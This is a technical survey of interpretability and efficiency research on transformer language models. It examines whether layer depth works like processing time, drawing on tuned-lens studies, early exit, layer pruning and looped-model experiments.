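A tuned lens can produce the appearance of a guess followed by refinement by itself. If the state at some layer contained no information about the text, the translator would minimise its training loss by outputting the average of the model's final predictions. Words like "the" and "of" dominate this average. As the states at later layers gain information about the text, the readings become more specific. They would look like refinements of an earlier guess even if no later layer used that guess. To show that the guess comes from the model rather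 than the lens, one would have to change it and find that the refinement changes too.

#### Wrong answers settle at about the same layer

If layers refine a guess until it is good enough, uncertain answers might take longer to settle. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, using five models and 11 sets of multiple-choice questions. They used the tuned lens to find each question's prediction depth, the layer from which the top answer stays the same through the final layer. They used wrong answers as examples of uncertainty.

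The probability of the chosen answer jumped abruptly, at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, though wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. In the team's table, which counts some datasets more than once, 81 of 85 correlations between being wrong and settling late are positive. But 58 of the 85 are below 0.3, and the largest, 0.48, would account for less than a quarter of the variation. The link was stronger on tasks a model was good at, but this trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models.

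The study may understate the link. A model can be confident and wrong, so wrong answers are only a rough measure of uncertainty. The answers were also single letters. A model may work out the content of its answer gradually, then match it to "B" or "C" at a fixed layer. The jump would then mark only the matching. Even so, the results show that it is hard to tell from the settling layer whether a particular answer can be trusted.

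### Do late layers suppress correct answers?

Refinement can also make a prediction worse. Halawi and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts containing wrongly answered examples and found that readings from earlier layers were often less affected by the bad examples than the final output was. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern with the tuned lens in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where accuracy peaked partway through the layers and fell to chance by the last one.

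Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make a stronger claim about questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts whose answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3. Most did little better than guessing, and Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1".

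Yet linear classifiers could read the correct count from the residual stream at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers. Datta and colleagues argue that the models often compute the right answer and then suppress it in their last layers. They base this mainly on the logit lens, which they applied to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct answer from the probability of the model's final answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention added about 9 percentage points to this gap and its MLP added about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late increase, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP.

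A widening gap doesn't require suppression, however. Say the correct answer is 2, and the lens shows these probabilities:

| | "1" | "2" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| Final output | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The gap has grown by 19 points, while the correct answer has become ten times more likely. The gap tends to start near zero because early readings spread their probability over many tokens, and it always ends positive because the team chose only prompts that the model answered incorrectly, so some late growth is almost guaranteed.

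The classifier results are open to a similar doubt. Each classifier was trained to count one particular letter, whereas the model has to identify the letter from the prompt and move the count to the position where it answers. At that position in Qwen2.5-3B, the classifiers' accuracy stayed below 80%. This was still well above the model's own accuracy, so the model does fail to use some usable information.

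Patching gives the suppression account limited support. The team took the output of one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer from a run where the model favoured the right answer, and copied it into a run on a different prompt. This made the result 10–15% worse on their scale instead of improving it. A more decisive experiment would be to disable the last MLP on new prompts and check whether the model starts to count correctly.

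### Comparing layers with human thinking time

People who are asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before they remember Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for the same sequence in 18 language models. They recorded how much more likely the logit lens made the correct answer than a tempting wrong one at each layer, on a logarithmic scale. From this they calculated two numbers:

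- Change of mind is the strongest preference for the wrong answer at any layer, minus whatever preference for it remains at the end.
- Time to decision is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead.

In the four-layer example, the log-odds of Springfield over Chicago are −1, −2.7, 2.1 and 3.4. The change of mind is 2.7, and the time to decision is layer 3.

On questions with a tempting wrong answer, models generally settled on an answer at a later layer, and in several domains their preference between the answers also shifted more across layers. The pattern varied with model size. On questions about state and country capitals, GPT-2 favored the tempting answer throughout its layers and Llama 3.1 405B favored the correct one, while OLMo-2 13B switched from the tempting answer to the correct one.

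Word frequency could account for part of this. In the capitals test, the tempting answer was always the largest city, whose name is probably more common in text than the capital's. In questions without a tempting answer, such as one that paired Paris with Marseille, the correct answer was often the better-known city. If the lens favours common tokens in early layers, it would show a switch from the largest city to the capital in questions with a tempting answer, and no switch in the others.

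Two of the domains partly test whether word frequency explains the results. In a test on gender stereotypes, "woman" and "man" each served as both the right and the wrong answer, as did "valid" and "invalid" in a test on logical arguments. These were the only two domains where tempting answers did not reliably increase the change of mind. Models still took longer to decide there, which is harder to explain by word frequency. Results with the tuned lens were similar, but that lens can also produce common words as early guesses.

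The researchers also compared the models with people. Volunteers typed the names of capitals while software recorded every keystroke, including corrections. An existing dataset supplied the paths people's mouse pointers took as they chose between two animal categories. In many cases, the model's final probabilities predicted people's accuracy, response times or hesitations better when combined with a measure based on all the layers. Larger models were not always better predictors, and for animal categories they were worse.

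This shows that some questions are hard for both people and models. It doesn't show that a layer corresponds to a certain number of milliseconds, and Hu, Lepori and Franke say they did not try to match particular layers to particular moments. They compared each person's response time with a summary of all the layers. That summary can predict difficulty even if people and models find the answer in different ways.

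*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) uses depth more directly as a stand-in for processing time. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when brain activity crosses a threshold and spreads widely, an event called ignition. Rahbar trained linear classifiers to read grammatical and other properties from each layer, then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy across the layers. He used the curve's steepness to measure how ignition-like the rise in accuracy was.

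The index measures sharp transitions poorly. By definition, 4.39 divided by the index is the number of layers over which accuracy makes most of its rise. Ordinary transformers averaged an index of 130, which gives 0.03 layers. There are no states to measure between adjacent layers, so an index that high can only mean that accuracy jumped from one layer to the next. About 23% of the fits reached the maximum allowed value of 300.

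Rahbar gives two reasons for calling depth an imperfect proxy for time. One is that layers are "synchronous and parallel within each forward pass, not sequential stages". This is mistaken, because layers run in sequence and only the positions within a layer can run in parallel. The other reason is sound. Ordinary transformers have no recurrence, whereas in the brain, activity that crosses a threshold can feed back and sustain itself.

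## If an answer can be read early, are the remaining layers idle?

If a lens shows the final answer at layer 20 of 32, skipping the last 12 layers might save computation without changing the answer. Engineers have tried this by taking the output from an intermediate layer, a method called early exit, or by deleting deep layers. Both methods work well on some tests and fail badly on others, and the failures show what the skipped layers were doing.

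### How early exit works

A model with early exit produces each token in four steps:

1. It runs its layers up to a possible exit point.
2. An output head, which works like a logit lens or a tuned lens, turns the residual stream at that layer into probabilities for the next token.
3. A confidence rule reduces the probabilities to one score, such as the probability of the top token.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the model outputs the top token and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it continues.

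Each check for an early answer takes time, because it uses the output matrix to score the entire vocabulary. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, calculated that one check takes as much computation as 2.4 layers in a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters, and 9.2 layers in a 24-layer model with half a billion.

Early exit also causes a problem for later tokens. Attention in layer 25 uses the keys and values that layer 25 computed at every earlier position. If an earlier token exited at layer 14, layer 25 has no keys and values for it. The usual remedy is to copy the token's layer 14 state to each skipped layer and compute that layer's keys and values from the copy. This takes much less computation than running the layers, but it ignores whatever they would have added to the state.

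*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM; Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) tested this remedy on a T5 model, in which an encoder reads the input and an 8-layer decoder writes the output. Each token exited at the first layer whose top token matched the last layer's. This rule isolates the effect of the copied states, but a real system couldn't use it because it requires knowing the last layer's answer. The decoder used an average of only 1.53 layers per token, and its news summaries scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 when it used all 8 layers. Copying the exit layer's keys and values directly lowered the score to 23.02, so each layer has to compute its own.

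The team also compared three confidence rules that a real system could use. The table shows how many decoder layers per token each rule used to write summaries, given a limit (on a scale from 0 to 1) on how far they could differ from the full model's.

| Confidence rule | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two highest probabilities | 5.73 | 2.62 |
| Classifier trained to predict agreement with the last layer | 7.16 | 4.51 |
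| Similarity of the states before and after the latest layer | 8.00 | 7.97 |

With the best rules, the model ran up to about three times as fast. The last rule, which tests most directly whether the layers have become idle, barely sped up summarization. Kaplan found that a similar measure in a Qwen model barely correlated with whether an early token was acceptable. A residual stream that has almost stopped changing is therefore a poor sign that the answer is ready.

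Early layers can also be confident and wrong. *SpecBound* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the scores at layer $\ell$ of $L$ by $1 + \alpha(1 - \ell/L)$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, before applying softmax. This flattens the probabilities most at early layers, so a token there needs a larger lead to pass the threshold.

### Training changes what the middle layers hold

Schuster and colleagues had trained the T5 model in CALM to predict the next token from every decoder layer, with more weight on the later ones. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to Llama models. They continued training existing models with a loss on intermediate layers' predictions, and randomly skipped layers during training, the later ones more often. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

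| Model | Training | Last layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary | 4.32 | 1,900 |
| Llama 2 7B | LayerSkip | 4.30 | 8.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 5.63 | 110,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | LayerSkip | 5.38 | 12.2 |

A perplexity of 110,000 is about what Llama 3 would get if it assigned equal probability to each of its roughly 128,000 tokens. Ordinary training seems to cause such poor predictions. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, predictions from the last layer improved, but those from the middle layer became drastically worse.

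The LayerSkip loss trains the middle layers to hold a next-token prediction that the output matrix can read. Successful early exits after such training show that a transformer can learn to work this way. They provide little evidence about ordinary models, which are not trained to make predictions at intermediate layers. The training can also make the last layer less accurate. Llama 3 8B's last-layer score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, fell from 66.5% to 60.5%.

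Even with LayerSkip training, half the layers were not enough for open-ended questions. Without it, Llama 2 7B answered 25.1% of one set correctly at the last layer and 0.06% at the middle layer. LayerSkip raised the middle-layer figure to only 4.07%.

Elhoushi and colleagues therefore use the early layers to draft several tokens and the remaining layers to check them all at once. This made text generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast with almost no loss of quality. The speedup comes from the parallel checking, and the later layers still process every drafted token. In one summarisation test, the later layers rejected about 31% of the tokens that the first 8 of 32 layers had drafted.

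### Do newer models allow less early exit?

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, argue that early exit has become less useful as models have improved. They define a score that combines the share of layers skipped with how closely an intermediate layer's output resembles the final one. For an exit at layer $\ell$,

$$A_\ell = \tilde{S}_\ell^{\,\alpha} \left(\frac{L-\ell}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

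Here $\tilde{S}_\ell$ is the cosine similarity between the token scores at layer $\ell$ and those at the last layer, rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two factors. If $\alpha$ is 1/2, an exit halfway up the stack with a rescaled similarity of 0.72 scores $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.5} = 0.6$. A model's overall score is the average over all layers except the last.

The team also estimated how much computation early exit could save. Each token exited at the first layer whose scores were similar enough to the last layer's. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points.

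| Model | Year | Score | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2024 | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The savings are tiny, even though the exit rule had access to the final output. Among 19 models, several other recent ones scored low, including Gemma 3 (0.42), Nemotron-Cascade-8B (0.43) and Ministral 3 8B (0.44). Llama 3 8B with LayerSkip training scored 0.54.

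The downward trend is uneven. Scores fell from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but the Qwen models' scores rose from 0.36 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest score of all. The score is only a rough guide to actual savings. Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 7B scored almost the same, but Llama 2 could skip nearly 50 times as much on MMLU.

Part of the problem is how the score treats similarity. If $\alpha$ is 1/2 and the original cosine $S$ is rescaled to $(1+S)/2$, a 32-layer model whose intermediate scores were unrelated to its final ones would still get 0.47. A model whose scores matched the final ones at every layer would get 0.67. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee the same prediction. The score pairs (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine of 0.995 but rank different tokens first.

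Wei and colleagues explain the decline by better training data and newer architectures, which leave fewer redundant layers. They support this with several comparisons:

- **Pretraining:** Early in the training of Pythia-12B, similarity to the final layer rose almost evenly with depth. By the end it stayed low through the middle layers and rose late.
- **Instruction tuning:** The version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions came to resemble its final output at later layers than the base version did.
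- **Architecture:** An ordinary transformer scored higher than a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token, and a state space model, which replaces attention with a running state. But GPT-OSS-20B is itself a mixture-of-experts model.
- **Size:** Larger models mostly scored higher within the same family.

Pretraining is the best-supported reason, because LayerSkip independently found that the middle layers became less readable during training. But neither experiment shows that the middle layers hold less information about the answer, since both read them with the model's own output matrix, without a translator.

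Kaplan tested layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B with and without a trained translator. He counted a token as acceptable if it was among the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the full model's probability. Applying the output matrix directly gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, while using the translator gave one 61–78% of the time, depending on the type of text. A larger, nonlinear translator barely improved on this, so the remaining errors probably occur because the layer doesn't yet hold the necessary information. Newer models may therefore store their intermediate predictions in a different format rather than form them later.

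### What still changes after the top token settles

Suppose "Springfield" becomes the top token at layer 20 with a probability of 0.4 and stays on top through layer 32, where its probability is 0.9. At both layers, three other tokens share the remaining probability equally.

| Actual next token | Loss at layer 20 | Loss at layer 32 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springfield | $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$ | $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$ | −0.81 |
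| One of the other three | $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ | $-\ln 0.033 = 3.40$ | +1.79 |

If the final probabilities are accurate, "Springfield" follows in 90% of such cases, and the last 12 layers lower the average loss by $0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.1 \times 1.79 = 0.55$ nats. This is more than the 0.38 nats that Llama 2 7B lost when researchers shuffled a third of its layers. A plot of the top token would show no change over those 12 layers. If the program always picks the top token, stopping at layer 20 gives the same word. If it samples from the probabilities, stopping at layer 20 makes it pick a word other than "Springfield" 60% of the time instead of 10%.

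Layers this late also matter a lot in real models. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed the last layer of Llama 2 7B, which raised perplexity on books from 7.60 to 13.37, a loss increase of 0.56 nats per token. Nearly all of the increase came from removing the MLP. Removing only the attention part raised perplexity to just 7.65. The paper suggests that the last MLP works as part of the output head.

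We also can't tell whether the top token has settled until the remaining layers have run. In one example from Elhoushi and colleagues, Llama 1 7B was writing Python code. "range" was the top token as early as layer 7, lost the top rank between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. The model would have produced the right token if it had exited at layer 20, but not at layer 24.

The later layers also prepare keys and values for future tokens. How much these matter seems to depend on the model. Copying states hardly reduced the quality of CALM's summaries, but its decoder was trained to predict from every layer and could always attend to a fully computed encoder. In further measurements that Kaplan summarises, every token exited early, and errors in the copied states built up over long answers. Quality fell by about one rating point when tokens exited at half depth and severely when they exited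 at a third. Csordás and colleagues found that most late layers of Llama 3.1 70B hardly affect later positions, which suggests that exiting at a later layer should reduce quality less.

### Averages hide the tokens that need every layer

Kaplan tested early exit on 60 arithmetic word problems that three models solved perfectly with all their layers. Tokens could exit at half depth if their probability exceeded a threshold. The table shows the number of correct answers and, in brackets, the share of tokens that exited early.

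| Model | All layers | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 (55%) | 11 (46%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 (69%) | 34 (57%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 28 (78%) | 40 (74%) |

At the lower threshold, Qwen2.5-7B got only 12 problems right, yet 87% of its early tokens were acceptable, the highest share among seven types of text. An answer had about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five determined whether it was correct. If each of those five is right 72.5% of the time and the other 195 are always right, only 20% of answers are correct, even though 99.3% of all tokens are.

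Kaplan's measure is also lenient at critical points such as just before a number, where many different digits are plausible. He warns that a wrong date or name in ordinary prose would go unnoticed in the same way.

Tokens that look easy can also need many layers. In the Python example, the word "for" at the start of a loop needed all 32 layers before the model's top prediction stopped changing. The average across tokens was 23.45 layers, so even a perfect exit rule that required no computation itself could have saved only about a quarter of the computation.

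The errors also spread, because the model continues from text that includes each wrong token. When Kaplan made every token exit at layer 12 of a 24-layer model, the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. *LiteStage* (2025) found that skipping layers can also make answers longer, which reduces the savings.

### Deleting deep layers

Pruning removes layers permanently. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of layers whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, then repaired some of the damage with a little fine-tuning. Llama 2 models kept most of their MMLU score until about half the layers were gone, then fell to the level of guessing. Qwen models fell at about 20%.

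In the same models, the loss on ordinary text rose steadily from the first layers removed. So a flat score followed by a sudden fall doesn't show that the layers removed earlier were idle or that the last one removed was critical. Suppose the right option leads by 1, and removing each percent of the layers reduces that lead by 0.02. The answer stays correct until half the layers are gone and then changes, although every layer contributed equally.

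Early answers do especially well on multiple-choice tests. Without special training, the middle layer of Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 507 on Wikipedia text but still scored 49.2% on MMLU, compared with 55.2% for the last layer.

The format doesn't fully explain the difference. Removing any number of layers made Llama 2 70B worse at GSM8K, but also at HellaSwag, which is multiple-choice. When Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its score again stayed flat at first. They conclude that the deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

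The choice of layers to remove also determines which abilities the model keeps. Men and colleagues removed the layers of Llama 2 7B that changed the direction of the residual stream least, and compared the result with that of LaCo, an earlier method that merges layers. Both methods shrank the model by about 27%.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | MMLU | News summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.4 | 19.4 |
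| ShortGPT | 44.0 | 0.7 |
| LaCo | 26.5 | 15.6 |

ShortGPT almost preserved the MMLU score but destroyed the ability to summarise, while LaCo did roughly the opposite. Someone who looked only at MMLU would conclude that ShortGPT had removed redundant layers.

Long answers had made earlier layer experiments hard to interpret. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) avoided them by asking arithmetic questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scoring only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B could still substantially reduce accuracy, so the damage affects the calculation itself and not just writing out the answer.

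They then removed a quarter of the layers from three models and fine-tuned all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the original models.

| Model | Original | Pruned, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the pruned Llama scored 0.9% and the pruned Qwen 2.1%. With fine-tuning, the remaining layers could relearn much of the lost ability, but that doesn't show the deleted layers had been idle.

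### Exit layers as a clock

Kaplan's measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B contradict the idea that a given layer marks about the same stage for every text, as it would if depth worked like a clock. He let tokens exit at layer 14 of 28 and set a separate threshold for each type of text so that 90% of the tokens exiting there would be acceptable.

| Text | Tokens that could exit at layer 14 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 96% |
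| Customer-service replies | 57% |
| Explanations in English | 22% |
| The same explanations in Chinese | 8% |

The last two rows cover the same topics, so subject matter can't explain the difference between them, although no native speaker had checked the Chinese prompts. The same layer can therefore be late enough for one text and too early for another.

Early exit does support a weaker link between depth and progress. In all three models Kaplan tested, predictions became more acceptable with depth. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of acceptable tokens rose from 62% at layer 10 to 69% at layer 16 and 79% at layer 21. But staged composition, a smooth path and averaging would all produce such a rise.

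The variation between tokens doesn't show that a model can identify which ones need more layers, either. Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, trained small 12-layer models to vary how many middle layers they skipped for each token. For the same estimated computation, these models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers.

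## What changes when the same layers are run repeatedly?

A looped model runs the same layers several times with the same weights. Depth behaves most like time in these models, because one fixed rule acts on one state for a countable number of steps. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) describes this approach as treating depth as "time". But the fixed rule is a full pass through the repeated layers. Those layers can differ a lot from one another, and the design doesn't determine what a single pass accomplishes.

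### A core between entry and exit layers

Dehghani and colleagues brought looping to transformers in 2018 with the Universal Transformer. It applies one block repeatedly, and a halting rule stops the process separately at each position.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, scaled the idea up to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, known as Huginn. Two entry layers $P$ process the text $x$, a core $R$ of four layers runs $r$ times, and two exit layers $C$ turn the final state into probabilities:

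$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random noise. The core receives the processed input $e$ again on every pass, which helps the state end up in the same place wherever it started. With 32 passes through the four-layer core, the model's eight layers unfold into $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers. The number of passes varied randomly during training, so the exit layers learned to read the state after many different pass counts.

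### How much extra passes help

Accuracy rises steeply over the first passes and then levels off. Random guessing would score 25% on each of these multiple-choice tests.

| Passes | SciQ (science facts) | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 49.1% | 43.5% | 23.4% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 25.3% |
| 16 | 93.9% | 69.5% | 64.7% | 31.3% |
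| 32 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 65.2% | 31.4% |

On GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning, accuracy rose from 0% with one pass to 34.8% with 32. Single-pass scores are low partly because the core starts from a random state and has only one pass to replace it with something useful.

Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the ordinary model solved 1.8% of GSM8K problems and the looped model solved 9.0%. However, the looped model needs about as much computation as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The comparison shows that running layers repeatedly can make better use of a fixed number of weights, but not that it works better than using the same computation on different layers.

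The number of useful passes also depends on the text. In one test, the model stopped once the KL divergence between the predictions of two successive passes fell below 0.0005. Stopping this way barely changed the quality of conversations. Questions about moral scenarios took an average of 3.5 more passes than questions about high-school mathematics. The tenth pass can therefore complete the process for one token but not for another.

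### Settling, drifting and orbiting

A one-number model shows what can happen as the passes continue. Suppose each pass multiplies the state by $\rho$ and then adds the input, which is 1. Starting from 10, three values of $\rho$ give three kinds of behaviour:

| $\rho$ | State after each pass | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 4, 3, 2.5, ... | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 11, 12, 13, 14, ... | Drifts |
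| −1 | −9, 10, −9, 10, ... | Orbits |

With $\rho = 0.5$, the state settles at 2 from any starting point, and doubling the input would double the final state. The final state therefore depends only on the input. If the model added the input only at the beginning, the state would shrink towards 0 and the input's effect would disappear.

After a loop settles, the state can still change from layer to layer within each pass. If one layer halves the state and the next adds 1, the settled state alternates between 1 and 2. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues found this pattern in three of four looped models, including Huginn (*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Each layer's output approached its own fixed point, so the state followed the same closed path on every pass. The state kept drifting in the fourth model, Ouro, which runs all 24 of its layers four times without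 adding the input again.

Geiping and colleagues also saw orbits and steady drifts for individual tokens in Huginn, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette. They suggest that a drifting state could help the model count its passes. They saw these paths in PCA plots, which can make even random walks look orderly. Blayney and colleagues searched for the paths in the full space and found that only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. Using the long system prompt from the original plots raised this to 0.14%. Both figures depend on thresholds set by eye, but such behaviour was rare at every setting they tried.

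The team trained small models that differed mainly in $\rho$, the share of the old state that each pass keeps. Training used at most 16 passes, but models with $\rho = 0.25$ remained stable for up to 128. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose when the models ran more passes than in training. An ordinary residual connection also keeps the whole state, which may help explain why states left their normal range when researchers repeated the central layer of Llama 2.

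Stability limits the benefit of repeated passes, because a pass that no longer changes the state can't improve the answer. *Solve the Loop* (2026) therefore runs its refinement module until the state almost stops changing. The number of passes depends on how quickly the solver approaches the fixed point, so it need not match the number of reasoning steps in the problem.

### What a loop guarantees

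The five claims in "depth is time" fare differently depending on whether one compares whole passes or the layers within a pass.

| Claim | From pass to pass | Within a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Layers execute in order | True by construction | True by construction |
| Each step depends on the last | Each pass needs the previous state, but its influence may fade | As uncertain as in an ordinary model |
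| Shared coordinates | The same weights read the state at the same point of every pass | Layers may use different formats |
| Small steps, slowly changing rule | The rule is fixed; steps shrink if the loop settles | Guarantees neither |
| Same number, same stage | Different tokens settle after different numbers of passes | Each layer tends to keep its role |

*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) explains that attention in its design connects positions within a pass but not across passes. Each pass can therefore affect the next only through the state.

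The difference between passes and layers also matters for the logit lens. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to every layer of Huginn over 16 passes on arithmetic problems. The readings jumped back and forth with a period of four layers. After the fourth core layer, the lens gave words like "unity" and "friendships", but sending the same state through the model's exit layers gave digits. After the first core layer, the lens gave mostly digits, and the exit layers gave general words such as "answer". Joining these readings into one curve would suggest that the answer appeared and disappeared 16 times.

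Blayney and colleagues found that each pass often repeats the stages of a whole ordinary model. In Ouro, the spread of each layer's attention followed a pattern similar to that of Llama models and repeated on every pass. Ouro has no separate exit layers, so its early layers must turn a nearly finished prediction back into a form that the rest of the loop can use. Its logit-lens accuracy therefore falls and recovers within each later pass. Huginn's pattern also repeated, but it didn't resemble that of any ordinary model the team knew.

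### Does one pass perform one step of reasoning?

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) points out that the same weights can carry out different operations depending on the state they receive, so sharing weights doesn't by itself guarantee that a model following a path through a graph will move one step on each pass. Similarly, a loop in a computer program can run the same code each time while a variable determines what the code does.

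*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports on a small looped transformer that behaved as expected. The model learned single facts and two-step chains from an artificial dataset. It ran its block twice, and the second pass combined the two facts. Reusing the block could solve the problem that Biran and colleagues suspected in ordinary models, where the second lookup comes too late to use facts stored in lower layers. But the looped model made many mistakes on combinations unlike those in its training data, even though the first result was available in time.

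Lu and colleagues found little sign of such steps in Huginn. They selected 67 problems that the model answered correctly, such as $2 \times 3 + 1$, where the intermediate result is 6 and the final answer is 7. If the model worked in steps, the 6 should have become prominent first. Instead, both numbers quickly became more prominent over the first few passes, and the final answer was generally ahead. The test covered only the last position and used very easy sums, so the model could have worked out the 6 elsewhere or recalled the answer directly.

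When the model didn't write out its reasoning, extra passes through the layers hardly improved its accuracy on GSM8K, which was 3.1% with 4 passes, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. It scored 24.9% when it wrote out its reasoning, or 38.1% with more lenient marking.

#### Repeating a layer or repeating a sequence

Another experiment shows that the benefit of extra computation depends on the order in which the layers run. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) compared two ways of running layers 9 to 17 of a 28-layer model four times. Both ran 55 layers in total, counting repeats. Repeating the whole block raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems from 70.0% to 78.7%, while running each layer four times before moving to the next raised it from 69.4% to 70.9%.

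The second version gave each repetition a quarter of the usual step size, so it resembled a numerical solver taking finer steps along the same path. The small gain suggests that coarse steps were not the main problem. Unlike finer steps, looping the block lets layer 9 receive what layer 17 has computed. Other versions that repeated single layers moved the state 2 to 4.5 times as far as the block loop did but gained at most 1.7 points, so the distance a state travels is a poor measure of progress.

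#### A test with known intermediate results

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) uses a task in which every step is known. Each new state is the previous state times the next input, plus 1, modulo 50. The inputs 3, 7 and 4 give the states 3, 22 and 39, because $3 \times 7 + 1 = 22$ and $22 \times 4 + 1 = 89$, which leaves 39 when divided by 50.

The CODI model produces a fixed number of vectors, usually six, at extra positions between the question and the answer, where another model would write out its reasoning. Its extra steps occur at successive positions in the sequence rather than through looped layers, but they raise the same question of whether a model with room for several steps uses them one at a time.

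On short problems, CODI computed the intermediate result. To check that it used this result, the researchers copied in a state from a problem with a different intermediate value but the same last input. Copying the state in at the start of the extra positions changed the answer to the other problem's in 90% of cases. At the fifth extra position, this happened in only 0.5% of cases, so the later positions contributed almost nothing to this calculation.

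With four or more multiplications, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably readable. Varying the number of extra positions from 1 to 20 did not reliably lengthen the chain.

Liang and Pan trace this to information that the task lets the model discard. If the next input is 10, the model no longer needs to know whether its state was 22 or 27, because 220 and 270 both leave a remainder of 20 when divided by 50. With a prime number in place of 50, multiplication by a nonzero input never merges two states, so the whole history still matters. CODI's accuracy was 91% for 48 and 44% for 50, but only 8–9% for the primes 41, 43 and 47, where the intermediate results were no longer readable either. A model that wrote out every step solved all problems for 41 and 91% for 47, but only 29% for 43.

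These models were very small, and Liang and Pan leave open whether looped transformers behave the same way. But their results show why the number of steps available to a model is weak evidence of how many it uses.

### Growing a model instead of looping it

Ordinary training can also leave a model with repeating layers. In depth growing, developers start with a shallow model, copy layers in its middle, and continue training. The copies begin with the same weights but can then change separately. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with looped ones. The table shows results for versions based on a 1.7-billion-parameter design. The reasoning tests include copying words and working out $c$ from "a=3, b=8, c=a".

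| Model | Different layers | Layers run | Loss on ordinary text | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 34.6% |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 48.0% |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 35.4% |
| Middle 4 of 12 layers run four times | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 39.9% |
| All 12 layers run twice | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 41.2% |
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 16.6% |
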